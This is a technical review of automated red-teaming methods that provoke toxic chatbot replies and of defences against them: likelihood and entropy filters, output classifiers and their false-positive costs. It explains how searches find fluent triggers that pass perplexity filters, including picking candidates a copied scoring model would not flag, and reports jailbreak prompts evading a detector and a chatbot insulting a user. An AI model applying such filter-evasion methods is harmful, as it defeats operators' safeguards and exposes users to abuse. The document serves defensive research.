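Training starts from harmless Reddit conversations. The adversary, a language model, writes two continuations, and the defender replies to each. The reward ranks the two results, and preference training makes the adversary more likely to write continuations like the one that led to the higher-ranked result. The process repeats from each result, so the adversary also learns to attack over several turns.

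All the defenders in the attack experiments were base models, which are trained to continue text but not tuned to act as chat assistants. A base model given the first half of an offensive paragraph will often write the second half, whereas an assistant is trained to answer or refuse. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence about chat assistants.

Hardy and colleagues ran the main comparison over three turns against the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

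| Adversary | Mean loss of its text (nats) | Mean unsafety of replies | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter ($\gamma = 0.25$) | 3.67 | 0.425 | 39.0% |
| Llama fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts | 3.53 | 0.113 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automatic attack | 4.42 | 0.071 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 0.084 | 3.0% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 0.062 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter succeeded about five times as often as the best alternative. Its text had a loss 0.6 nats higher than untuned Llama's, or about 1.8 times the perplexity. The human-written prompts had an even higher loss, so a likelihood filter strict enough to block ASTPrompter would also block many messages that people write. The published table swaps the citations for the AdvPrompter and human-written rows, so it may have swapped their results too.

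The paper also reports that the rate of unsafe content ranges from 22% to 75.8% across models. These figures appear to be mean unsafety scores for models attacking copies of themselves: 0.227 for Llama, 0.249 for Qwen and 0.758 for Mistral. A mean score differs from the share of replies judged unsafe, as the first row of the table shows. The range also omits TinyLlama, a much smaller model, which scored 0.066. Llama's score against itself is lower here than in the main comparison, and its text also has a lower loss, which suggests that the researchers gave likelihood more weight.

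Hardy and colleagues tried every pairing of the four models. The Mistral adversary scored between 0.66 and 0.76 against all four defenders, while the TinyLlama adversary scored between 0.06 and 0.07. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral did so well because its training lacked safety measures, and they take this as a reason to add such measures early in training. But Mistral was no weaker than the others as a defender; the Llama adversary, for example, scored 0.205 against Mistral and 0.227 against Llama. Differences between adversaries explain almost all of the variation in scores, as one would expect if every base model tends to continue any text in the same tone.

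The researchers say that many of the adversary's attacks contained stereotypes, sexual content or politically polarising material. They removed unsafe conversations from the starting material but put no such limit on what the adversary wrote, and the second term of the reward can favour an adversary whose own text is unsafe. When the TinyLlama adversary attacked GPT-2, the mean unsafety was 0.494 for the whole exchange but only 0.160 for GPT-2's part. ASTPrompter shows that an attack can have a low loss, but a toxicity filter on the input might still catch many of its messages.

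In their experiments, lowering $\gamma$, which gives less weight to likelihood in the search, produces more unsafe replies and less probable text. Yet among the messages from any one adversary, including the baselines, the more probable ones succeed more often. These perplexity results are compatible because the first compares adversaries with different goals, while the second compares messages from the same adversary. An adversary optimized only for success tends towards unusual text, but its most unusual messages aren't its most effective. A likelihood filter would therefore remove mainly the less effective attacks. These results come from a single training run per setting.

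The attack messages are also useful as training data. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer ordinary continuations over the adversary's. Its mean unsafety under attack then fell from 0.160 to 0.076 on one set of starting prompts and from 0.082 to 0.046 on another. They didn't report whether the model became worse at anything else.

A similar search works on chat-tuned models, though with messages that are far from neutral. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, rewarded prompts for drawing harmful replies and for being probable under a language model. Of the prompts they developed against the chat version of Gemma 2B, 85% succeeded against that model and 27% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Prompts developed against Llama 2 succeeded against GPT-4o 65% of the time. The examples they give to explain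 the reward are harmful requests, such as one for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy's work, so they contain plenty of harmful content for a classifier of incoming messages to detect.

### When a search fools its classifier

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, appear to have found neutral messages that draw toxic replies from a chat-tuned model, a result ASTPrompter lacks. Their search rewards an adversary model for drawing toxic replies and for trying messages unlike its earlier ones, which stops it from repeating one success. Using the smallest GPT-2 as the adversary, they found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Llama 2's developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% with the same classifier on a standard set of prompts.

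Nearly all of the replies in the paper's 14 different examples are muddled corrections, which look quite different from abuse. Asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, Llama 2 answers politely that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient, and the classifier gives this a toxicity probability of 0.987. In other examples, Llama 2 insists that dogs can't be in a litter (0.668) or that college football isn't a real activity (0.51). The reply closest to an insult is that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences.

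Hong and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to explain why whenever a question makes no sense, which probably contributed to these replies. Their search found questions that triggered such explanations. The researchers had trained neither the chatbot nor the classifier, which comes from work on implicit hate speech. Saying that a human group lacks feelings or abilities is often hateful, and the classifier may have reacted to the same pattern in sentences about cats.

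A search can exploit such a mistake because its reward depends on the classifier's score, not on actual harm. The problem gets worse as chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot gives a truly toxic reply to one message in 20,000, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200. Even with random messages, 40,000 replies would include about two real successes and 200 false ones. A search that learns from its successes would learn mostly from the false ones.

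Hong and colleagues were aware of the risk and compared their classifier with others. However, they used replies from Dolly, a model without preference training, and a different main classifier than in the Llama 2 experiment. The main classifier in this comparison correlated strongly with two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92), but those could share its mistakes. They also used GPT-4 to label 3,000 replies from each method. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81, but this matches their published counts only if "not toxic" is the category being detected. The same counts imply that GPT-4 labeled 47% of the flagged replies as not toxic.

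They also asked 16 people to provoke Llama 2 for five minutes each. None of the 100 attempts drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers take this as evidence that automatic search finds failures that people miss. Another explanation is that the people were trying to get real abuse, which Llama 2 rarely produces, and had no reason to ask odd questions about cats.

Lee and colleagues ran their own version of the curiosity-driven method against the same Llama 2 model, with Llama Guard as the classifier, and found no prompt with a toxicity score above 0.2. Their experiment differed from the original in other ways too, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference in results. They also warn that rewarding toxicity too strongly leads a search towards "spurious modes of the toxicity classifier", meaning text that scores highly for the wrong reasons. Wichers and colleagues' search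 had the same problem.

An independent check on the reply is essential when the message is mild, because if the reply also looks harmless, a high toxicity score may be the only evidence that anything went wrong. By contrast, when an openly hostile message draws a hostile reply, a reader can see why the attack worked.

### Ordinary users who trigger abuse by accident

No attacker is necessary if an everyday message can draw a toxic reply. The chance that a user's next message does so is

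$$\sum_m p(m)\, P(\text{toxic reply} \mid m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the user sends message $m$. A gibberish trigger has a $p(m)$ near zero, so it adds almost nothing to this sum however well it works. A common question that draws abuse once in a thousand times could add much more. ASTPrompter's likelihood term pushes the search towards messages with a high $p(m)$, but it uses the defender's probabilities as a stand-in. A base model's probabilities reflect the text it learned from, which may differ greatly from what people type to a chatbot.

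Si and colleagues' experiments with everyday messages give a rough idea of the size of this sum for older chatbots. Perspective rated 0.71% of the replies from each of the two larger BlenderBots as toxic. If each message carried that risk independently, a user who sent 20 messages would have about a 13% chance of getting at least one toxic reply. A chatbot handling a million messages a day would give about 7,100 toxic replies daily. The safety classifier gave lower rates, 0.31% and 0.10%, and some of the replies Perspective flagged were probably false alarms.

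Such incidents still happen. Capital FM's *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* (2026) describes a user who asked Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, to fix an emoji feature that no longer responded to double-clicks. Partway through the conversation, Yuanbao called the request stupid and told the user to get lost. An apology from Yuanbao's account attributed the reply to a rare system anomaly and said that neither the user's actions nor human intervention had caused it. Tencent began an internal review.

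The evidence for this case is screenshots, and the user later deleted the original post. One incident also doesn't show how often this happens. But if the account is accurate, the user's request for help with code contained nothing that a filter on incoming messages should flag.

### How often current assistants reply toxically

Chat tuning greatly reduces toxic output from non-toxic prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* compares base models with their chat-tuned versions. The probability of toxic output from these prompts fell from 20.33% to 2.58% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.67% to 4.67% for Mistral 7B. The rates for single replies may be lower, because tests of this kind often count a prompt if any of several outputs is toxic. Toxic prompts still had a high probability of drawing toxic output from every model in the study.

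Two other recent studies measured how often models that continue text produce toxic output. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity, including some that followed non-toxic prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) found that the open model OLMo produced toxic output 0.6% of the time on a sample from RealToxicityPrompts. That collection mixes neutral prompts with ones already known to draw toxic text, and most of the prompts never drew any from the models in the study, even after repeated attempts.

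Current assistants also refuse direct requests for abuse. In *TriEval* (2026), chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, refused every adversarial prompt, including a request to write a message calling someone worthless. These refusals are little evidence of how the models respond to neutral messages, which contain no request for abuse to recognise and refuse.

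The text surrounding a message can make a toxic reply more likely. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had language models reply to posts in the role of social media users. Without examples of a user's writing, the models rarely gave toxic replies, while about 5% of the real users' comments were toxic. When the researchers added a user's past comments to the prompt, toxic replies became more common, particularly if those comments were toxic. A chatbot that keeps a long history or plays a character may therefore be more likely to turn abusive than tests with single messages suggest.

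The 2022 rates are still a reasonable guide to chatbots like DialoGPT that were trained on internet conversation with little or no safety tuning, but they are too high for current chat-tuned assistants. The newer studies don't provide exact replacements because they used different prompts, classifiers and ways of counting, and mostly tested small open models. None of them sent ToxicBuddy's messages to a current assistant or ran ASTPrompter against one, so the success rate of a deliberate search for neutral triggers against these assistants is still unknown.

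## Why a likelihood threshold misses fluent triggers

The argument that a likelihood filter will miss fluent triggers has four premises:

1. The filter measures how expected a message is.
2. The harm depends on how the chatbot replies.
3. Some expected messages draw toxic replies.
4. An automatic search can find those messages.

If all four are true, an adversary who knows about the filter can look for the most provocative message that still passes it:

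$$\max_{u} \; P(\text{toxic reply} \mid h, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(u) \leq \tau$$

Here $h$ is the conversation history, $u$ the message, $L(u)$ its loss and $\tau$ the filter's threshold. Lowering $\tau$ leaves the adversary fewer messages to choose from, but it also blocks more harmless ones. The premises imply that the adversary will have some success at any threshold that lets normal conversation through, but they do not establish how much. That amount matters because a filter that cut an attack's success rate from 20% to 2% would be well worth having.

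### Testing the premises

The filter computes a message's loss from its tokens, a scoring model and sometimes the conversation history, but not from the chatbot's reply to the message. It could still work if the unexpected messages were also the harmful ones. This is roughly true of gibberish triggers, but only because the search that produces them ignores readability. A different search need not produce unexpected text.

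There is good evidence that harm depends on the reply. Si and colleagues sent the same 4chan posts to two chatbots, and pairs of a non-toxic post and a toxic reply were nearly twice as common with BlenderBot as with TwitterBot. Such pairs were more common with TwitterBot for posts from each of the four Reddit forums. A filter that used GPT-2 as its scoring model would give a post the same loss whichever chatbot received it, so the loss can't explain the difference. If the operator used the chatbot itself as the scoring model, the loss would vary between chatbots, but it would measure how likely the chatbot was to write the post, not how it would reply.

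The evidence that expected messages can draw toxic replies is mixed. People wrote the posts that provoked Si and colleagues' chatbots, so the posts are ordinary in one sense, but the researchers didn't measure the posts' loss. Some of the posts were a stock question with a rare word in it, and the researchers suspect that the rare word pushed the chatbot into random output that was sometimes toxic. That would help a likelihood filter, because one rare word can raise the loss a lot in a message of five to twenty words. Other provoking posts, such as the question about the topic of a conversation, contain no unusual words.

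ASTPrompter gives more direct evidence because Hardy and colleagues measured loss. Their adversary's messages were about as probable as human-written text, and the more probable messages succeeded more often. But the defenders were base models, so the premise is well supported for chatbots with little safety training and largely untested for current assistants.

The same experiments support the premise about search, since ToxicBuddy, ASTPrompter and UTSC all produce provoking messages automatically.

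### Choosing one message out of ten

A UTSC adversary generates ten candidate messages and sends one, chosen by toxicity score. This selection might make the message easier to detect if candidates with extreme toxicity scores also tend to have high loss. The calculation below bounds how large this effect can be. It is this report's own derivation, not a published result about triggers.

Suppose the adversary draws $n$ candidates independently from the same distribution, and a test flags a share $a$ of such candidates. Whatever rule the adversary uses to pick, the test can flag the message it sends only if it would flag at least one of the $n$ candidates. Therefore

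$$P(\text{test flags the pick}) \;\leq\; 1 - (1 - a)^n \;\leq\; na$$

With ten candidates and a test that flags 5% of them, the middle expression is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and the looser limit $na$ is 50%. The test reaches 40% only if the adversary picks a flagged candidate whenever there is one. This would happen if the test used the adversary's selection score, for example if a defender ran the same toxicity classifiers as a UTSC-1 adversary and flagged the highest scores.

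A test whose score is independent of the selection score does much worse. It flags the adversary's pick 5% of the time, the same rate as for a candidate chosen at random. If toxic candidates tended to be more probable than the others, a likelihood filter would flag the pick even less often. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how perplexity and toxicity were related among their candidates, so a likelihood filter that flags 5% of candidates could in principle flag anything from almost none to 40% of the messages sent.

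Research on "best-of-$n$" sampling, in which a system generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, leads to the same limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the density $n u^{n-1}$ for the answer kept, where $u$ is the share of answers that score no higher. With $n = 10$, the highest-scoring answers become ten times as common, and middling ones become about fifty times rarer. Since no message becomes more than $n$ times as common, neither does any group of messages, including the group that a test flags.

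Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. They also prove that picking changes the distribution of answers by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

an expression that many earlier papers had treated as the exact value. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence, on average, a picked message gives that somebody picked it. For ten candidates the limit is 1.40 nats. Even a detector that knew both distributions perfectly would, on average, multiply the odds of an attack by a factor of only about four ($e^{1.40}$) after seeing one such message.

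The calculation leaves out the one-token trigger, which may raise the loss of all ten candidates. The share $a$ of these candidates that the filter flags may therefore be much higher than the share of ordinary messages it flags. Suppose a filter has a false-positive rate of 1% but flags 20% of the candidates because of their planted tokens. It would then flag 20% of the messages sent if loss and toxicity were independent, and up to 89% if they were perfectly aligned. The limit $na$ still holds when some candidates are more likely to be flagged than others, as long as $a$ is their average rate.

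An adversary could also use selection to evade the filter. With a copy of the scoring model, such as the freely available GPT-2, the adversary can discard every candidate the filter would flag and pick the most toxic of the rest. This fails only if the filter flags all ten candidates, which happens about once in a thousand attempts ($0.5^{10}$) if it flags half of all candidates, and practically never if it flags 5%. The adversary sometimes loses its most toxic candidate this way, but usually has several others.

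### Why the average perplexities don't settle the matter

UTSC-1 messages have an average perplexity of 160, about four times the average of 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation. Whether a filter could use this difference depends on how widely the values spread around each average, which Mehrabi and colleagues don't report.

To see how much the spread matters, suppose that losses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average perplexity is then $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, so it rises with the spread as well as with the typical loss. If ordinary messages have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and attacks have $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$, the AUROC is

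$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows three invented cases, all with average perplexities of exactly 39 and 160.

| Spread of ordinary losses ($\sigma_0$, nats) | Spread of attack losses ($\sigma_1$, nats) | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | above 0.99 | 99% |
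| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 24% |

The filter is almost perfect when the spreads are narrow, but it misses more than nine attacks in ten when they are wide. In the last case, a few attacks with extremely high perplexities raise the average. The median attack has a perplexity of 32, slightly below the median of 34 for ordinary messages. The filter catches those few attacks and is otherwise no better than guessing. The published averages are compatible with all three cases.

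The averages also don't show why UTSC-1 messages are less probable. Possible causes include the planted token and the selection of one message from ten candidates. Selection can raise the average perplexity by at most a factor of ten, because the selected message's perplexity can't exceed the sum of all ten candidates' perplexities. If the candidates had averaged 39, the selected messages could have averaged as much as 390.

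Measurements from another setting show that averages can mislead. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) uses Llama 2 to measure the perplexity of documents that an attacker plants for a question-answering system to retrieve.

| Collection | Mean perplexity, clean documents | Mean perplexity, planted documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
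| FiQA (financial questions) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On HotpotQA, the average perplexities are nearly equal, with that of the clean documents slightly higher. Yet a planted document had a higher perplexity than a clean one in 76% of pairs. Presumably a few very improbable clean documents pulled their average up. On a third collection, Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.548, close to guessing.

On FiQA, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. Its AUROC was 0.197, so a filter for unusually low perplexity would rank a planted and a genuine document correctly about 80% of the time. But *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that such a filter would penalise the most reliable genuine passages. Documents are longer than chat messages, and longer texts tend to have less variable average losses, so the losses of adversarial and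 ordinary messages could well overlap more in chat.

The comparison with 39 is also weak because that figure describes text that DialoGPT wrote, while an operator has to set the threshold for text that people write. People misspell words, use slang and mention names that are rare in the model's training data. A threshold that separates UTSC-1 from DialoGPT's own conversation might therefore flag a large share of real users.

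### A perplexity detector that never fired

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity detector on fluent attacks written mostly by people. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, messages meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse, from more than 40 public sources. The prompts use role-play, invented scenarios and similar devices rather than strange strings. The researchers ran each prompt on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and applied the detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the model complied with the harmful request.

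Pratap and colleagues had predicted this before looking at the data. They list the assumption behind each of six defences and work out the results to expect if fluent attacks violate it. Perplexity filters depend on attacks being less probable than normal text, and the predicted result was almost no detections at any threshold.

The 3,000 records provide less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. A prompt that doesn't exceed the lowest threshold can't exceed the other four. If one reference model scored all the prompts, as the paper's method description implies, the choice of target model didn't affect the detector either. In that case, the result is that none of 100 prompts exceeded the lowest threshold. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 100, which is the type of interval the researchers use elsewhere, extends to 3.7%, so the detector might catch a few per cent of similar prompts.

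Three features of the design also make the result less surprising. The researchers define the attacks they study as fluent text with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter will miss them almost by definition. They don't report running the detector on gibberish triggers, which would have shown whether it fires when it should. They also don't give a unit for the thresholds, which are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These are presumably multiples of some normal level, since a raw perplexity limit of 2 would flag nearly all text, but a reader can't tell how strict they were.

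The paper also says that the attacks had perplexities at or below those of harmless prompts and that no threshold could separate the two. It gives no perplexity figures for harmless prompts, and the researchers didn't test how often the filter would flag harmless prompts. The zero detections show that the attacks passed the thresholds tested, but they are weaker evidence that no threshold would have worked.

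Missing an attack does no damage when the model refuses anyway. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. With the filter in place, nearly all the successful attacks were on the other two, IBM's Granite 4.1 (52% of prompts) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (11%). Google's Gemma 4 complied with 5% of the prompts with the filter and none without it. A filter that only blocks prompts can't cause a model to comply, so that difference probably reflects variation between runs or errors in the automatic labels.

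The audit's result thus matches that of Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which caught none of 23 human-written jailbreaks. Neither study used a search that deliberately kept perplexity low. Prompts that people wrote and shared, without adapting them to this defence, were enough to pass it.

### Following the model's uncertainty through a message

A detector doesn't have to reduce a message to one average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues treat a prompt as a sequence and look for the point at which an attacker's added text begins. At each position $t$, the model has a probability for every token $v$ that could come next, and the entropy

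$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

measures how uncertain it is, where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. Entropy differs from loss because it doesn't depend on which token actually follows. When a model considers fifty words equally likely, its entropy is high, but none of those fifty words would look especially odd. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that such positions suit an attacker, who has many plausible tokens to choose from and can pick one that helps the attack without making the text less fluent.

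The detector first needs a normal level to compare with. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. It subtracts the median entropy of the system prompt from each $H_t$ and divides by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, which gives a standardised value $Z_t$. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

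$$W_t = \max(0, \; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. This is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a statistical method from the 1950s for noticing a lasting shift in a stream of measurements.

Suppose the standardised entropies in the ordinary part of a prompt are 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The running total goes to 0.5, back to 0, up to 0.3 and back to 0. The attacker's text follows, with a value of 0.6 for each token. No single value is unusual, and neither is the average of any short window. But the total grows with every token and passes a threshold of 8 at the fourteenth token of the attacker's text.

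Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 harmless prompts and their 1,012 attacks, some of which came from methods designed to produce fluent text. Each attack is a harmful request followed by text that the method added. The table gives results with Llama 2 7B as the scoring model.

| What the detector scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole message | 0.46 |
| Highest average loss in any 15-token window | 0.77 |
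| Highest loss of any single token | 0.78 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.88 |
| Running total of loss | 0.92 |

The AUROC of 0.46 for perplexity is a poor guide to how well a perplexity filter would work in normal use, because the researchers chose the harmless prompts to make it fail. They sorted the fluent attacks into 70 perplexity bands, then picked harmless prompts to fill the bands in the same proportions. The overlap between the two groups is therefore partly built in, as the paper acknowledges, and all six scoring models gave an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The matching shows that harmless prompts with the same perplexities as the attacks exist, but not how common they are in real traffic. The researchers found them in a multilingual collection of questions and a large set of instructions.

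In the last row of the table, which matters most for likelihood filters, a running total of loss did better than a running total of entropy. The message's probabilities therefore contained useful evidence that was lost by averaging them over the whole message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still prefer entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it.

The entropy detector's advantage over windowed perplexity is less certain than the Llama 2 result suggests. On Vicuna 7B, the highest loss of any single token gave an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.82 for the entropy detector, and on Qwen2.5 7B the two tied at 0.91. When the researchers set the threshold without one attack method and then tested on that method, the entropy detector's F1 score was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 of windowed perplexity. That comparison favoured windowed perplexity by using its best window size for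 each test.

Length may explain part of the detector's success. Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe matching the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. The added text makes the attack prompts longer, and a running total can build up more over a longer message.

The entropy detector also flags too many harmless prompts to block messages on its own. In a smaller comparison with similarly matched prompts, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while a 15-token perplexity window caught 82% and flagged 37%. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the windowed filter flagged 99% of them and the entropy detector flagged 18%. They propose using the entropy detector to choose which messages a slower safety classifier examines.

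The detector's main limitation with conversational triggers is that it relies on a change within the message. The attacks in the test have a clear boundary between the request and the text added after it. A UTSC message has no such boundary, because the dialogue model writes everything after the first token in the same way. The planted first token may cause a brief spike, but the running total is designed to ignore brief spikes. Many triggers are also very short, which gives the running total little time to grow. ToxicBuddy learned from posts of 5 to 20 words, and the attack in the UTSC-1 example about cats was two words long.

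The detector could still flag a message with high entropy throughout, because its baseline comes from the system prompt rather than from the start of the message. But casual conversation is probably less predictable than an operator's instructions, so the detector would also flag many ordinary messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues claim success only for text added to the end of a prompt and leave other positions to future work.

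One could instead look for a change from one turn to the next. Pratap and colleagues tried this with a running total of harmfulness scores, in attacks that spread a harmful request over four turns. The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded (12%) and 523 of the 3,474 in which it failed (15%). They call the 523 false positives, but those conversations were also attempted attacks, so some of the alarms may have been justified. The detection rate is low either way, because each turn looked harmless on its own and there was nothing to add up.

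### Scoring the message in context

One could object that a good filter would use the conditional loss $L(u \mid h)$, which accounts for the conversation and so handles one-word turns and changes of subject better.

A defender could go further and compare the two losses:

$$L(u) - L(u \mid h) = \frac{1}{N} \log \frac{p(u \mid h)}{p(u)}$$

The difference between a message's loss on its own and its loss in context measures how much the history helps to predict the message. Suppose an answer about brushing a terrier has a loss of 4.5 nats on its own and 3.0 in context. The difference is 1.5, so the message fits the conversation. If the sentence about museum hours has a loss of 3.5 on its own and 4.2 in context, the difference is −0.7, and a filter could use that to flag the sentence even though it is fluent.

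A filter that checks whether a message fits the conversation would be a serious obstacle for universal triggers, since the same words can't fit every conversation. The adversary would have to write a new message each time, and one person couldn't find a trigger for everyone else to copy. The filter would also flag people who change the subject, so its false-positive rate would depend on how often they do.

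Triggers written for a particular conversation are a different matter, and UTSC shows why. The total conditional loss of a message splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(u \mid h) = -\log p(u_1 \mid h) \; - \; \sum_{j=2}^{N} \log p(u_j \mid h, u_1, \dots, u_{j-1})$$

The adversary plants the first token, $u_1$, and DialoGPT generates the rest of the message from that token and the conversation history. If the filter also scores messages with DialoGPT, the rest of the message looks like the model's normal output. Only the planted token and the selection among ten candidates can reveal the attack. A defender could score the first token separately so that its loss isn't averaged over the whole message. But real users also open messages with names, slang and typing errors, which can have high loss too, and nobody has published a test of such a detector on UTSC.

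The adversary could also leave out the planted token and have DialoGPT generate ten ordinary continuations. If users wrote like DialoGPT, the filter would flag these candidates at its false-positive rate, and the selection result would apply without the earlier caveat. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no filter could flag more than about 10% of the messages sent, and a filter whose score was independent of toxicity would flag 1%. These attacks would presumably succeed less often than UTSC-1, because the planted token seems to account for much of that attack's effect.

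ASTPrompter comes closest to a direct test, because its reward favours triggers with low loss under the defender itself, given the conversation history. Its success suggests that conditioning the loss on that history wouldn't be enough to stop such a search.

Conditional loss still measures how expected the message is, so the first two premises still apply. A defender who wants to predict harm can instead use the model's probabilities for the reply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) does something close to this by detecting toxic prompts from the scores that a model gives to each possible first token of its answer, which the model has to compute anyway. The method targets prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse, but a mild message that provokes an insult may produce no sign of refusal.

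### When attacks are rare

Even a filter that catches a fair share of fluent triggers may be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. The filter detects 30% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 30 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so the share of flagged messages that are attacks, known as precision, is

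$$\frac{30}{30 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.3\%$$

Only about one in 334 messages flagged by the threshold is a real attack. If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each flagged message, finding the 30 attacks it caught would take about 84 hours, and the threshold would still miss another 70.

Catching more attacks would hardly change this. A filter that caught all 100 at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1%. The false-positive rate matters far more. If the filter caught 30% of attacks, it could flag only about 30 harmless messages in the million, or 0.003%, for half of its alarms to be genuine. Estimating such a low rate takes hundreds of thousands of harmless messages, but the main comparison in the entropy detector experiments used about a thousand.

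The filter's precision depends on how common attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite estimates that 3% to 10% of the inputs in large deployment logs are toxic or unsafe, and one of their tests uses a stream with 4.2% attacks. At 4.2%, the same filter would have a precision of about 57%. But the estimates include every kind of toxic or unsafe input. People presumably typed most of these without any automatic search, so optimised triggers are probably much rarer.

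Other detectors have the same problem. Hu and colleagues note that even the best toxicity detectors of 2024 caught few toxic prompts when set to a low false-positive rate, which limits their usefulness where toxic prompts are rare.

An operator can block fewer harmless messages by sending flagged messages to a second check instead of blocking them immediately. Suppose the second check catches 90% of attacks, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and makes errors that are independent of the filter's. Of the 10,029 messages flagged by the filter, it would flag 27 attacks and about 100 harmless messages, which raises the precision to about 21%. It would also examine only about 1% of the traffic. However, it would not examine the 70 attacks that the filter missed, so the two stages together would catch 27 out of 100 attacks. The second check would catch 90 if it were applied to every message.

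## Detecting toxicity directly and replying safely

A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse directly, whereas a likelihood filter flags odd wording, which fluent triggers lack. An operator can run the classifier on the incoming message, the chatbot's draft reply, or both.

### Checking the message or the draft

The classifier can check the message while the chatbot is writing its reply, so it adds little delay. It would stop most UTSC-1 messages, which are usually toxic themselves, but miss most of the mild ones from UTSC-3 and ToxicBuddy.

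Human attackers can also provoke unsafe replies with messages that are not themselves unsafe. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, and they often tried profanity first. After the researchers changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages, but the chatbots gave more unsafe replies.

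A check on the draft can catch abuse that follows a harmless message. Let $A$ be the set of toxic replies, and let $c(y)$ equal 1 if the classifier flags reply $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. After history $h$ and message $u$, the chance that a toxic reply reaches the user is

$$\sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid h, u)\,\bigl(1 - c(y)\bigr)$$

The message appears only in the first factor. A trigger can make an insult more likely, but whether the classifier flags that insult doesn't depend on whether the trigger was gibberish, fluent or polite.

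The adversary can still search for messages that lead to toxic replies the classifier misses. The protection also weakens if the classifier scores the reply together with the conversation, because $c$ then also depends on $h$ and $u$, and the adversary's wording can affect the score. But a classifier needs that context to recognise that a reply agreeing with a slur is toxic. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, adding earlier turns raised a classifier's F1 score on attack conversations from 78.3 to 80.8.

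The main drawback of checking a draft is delay. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) timed dozens of moderation systems in *BELLS-O*. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter guard model, Qwen3Guard, took 0.13 seconds per reply on local hardware, and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds through OpenAI's service. Waiting for the draft can take longer than checking it. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds, and the user sees nothing until the classifier has the whole text.

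The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the classifier that checks the reply after every token, so the chatbot can show text immediately and stop when the classifier detects harm. Qwen3Guard's developers call the loss of accuracy modest. However, the user may read the start of an insult before the chatbot stops, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the system would interrupt about 18% of harmless 200-token replies.

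*Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests a system for forecasting harm in unfinished replies. The paper uses a rule from Qwen3Guard that requires two unsafe verdicts in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the 18% to about 0.02%. The real improvement would be smaller because consecutive verdicts are based on almost the same text.

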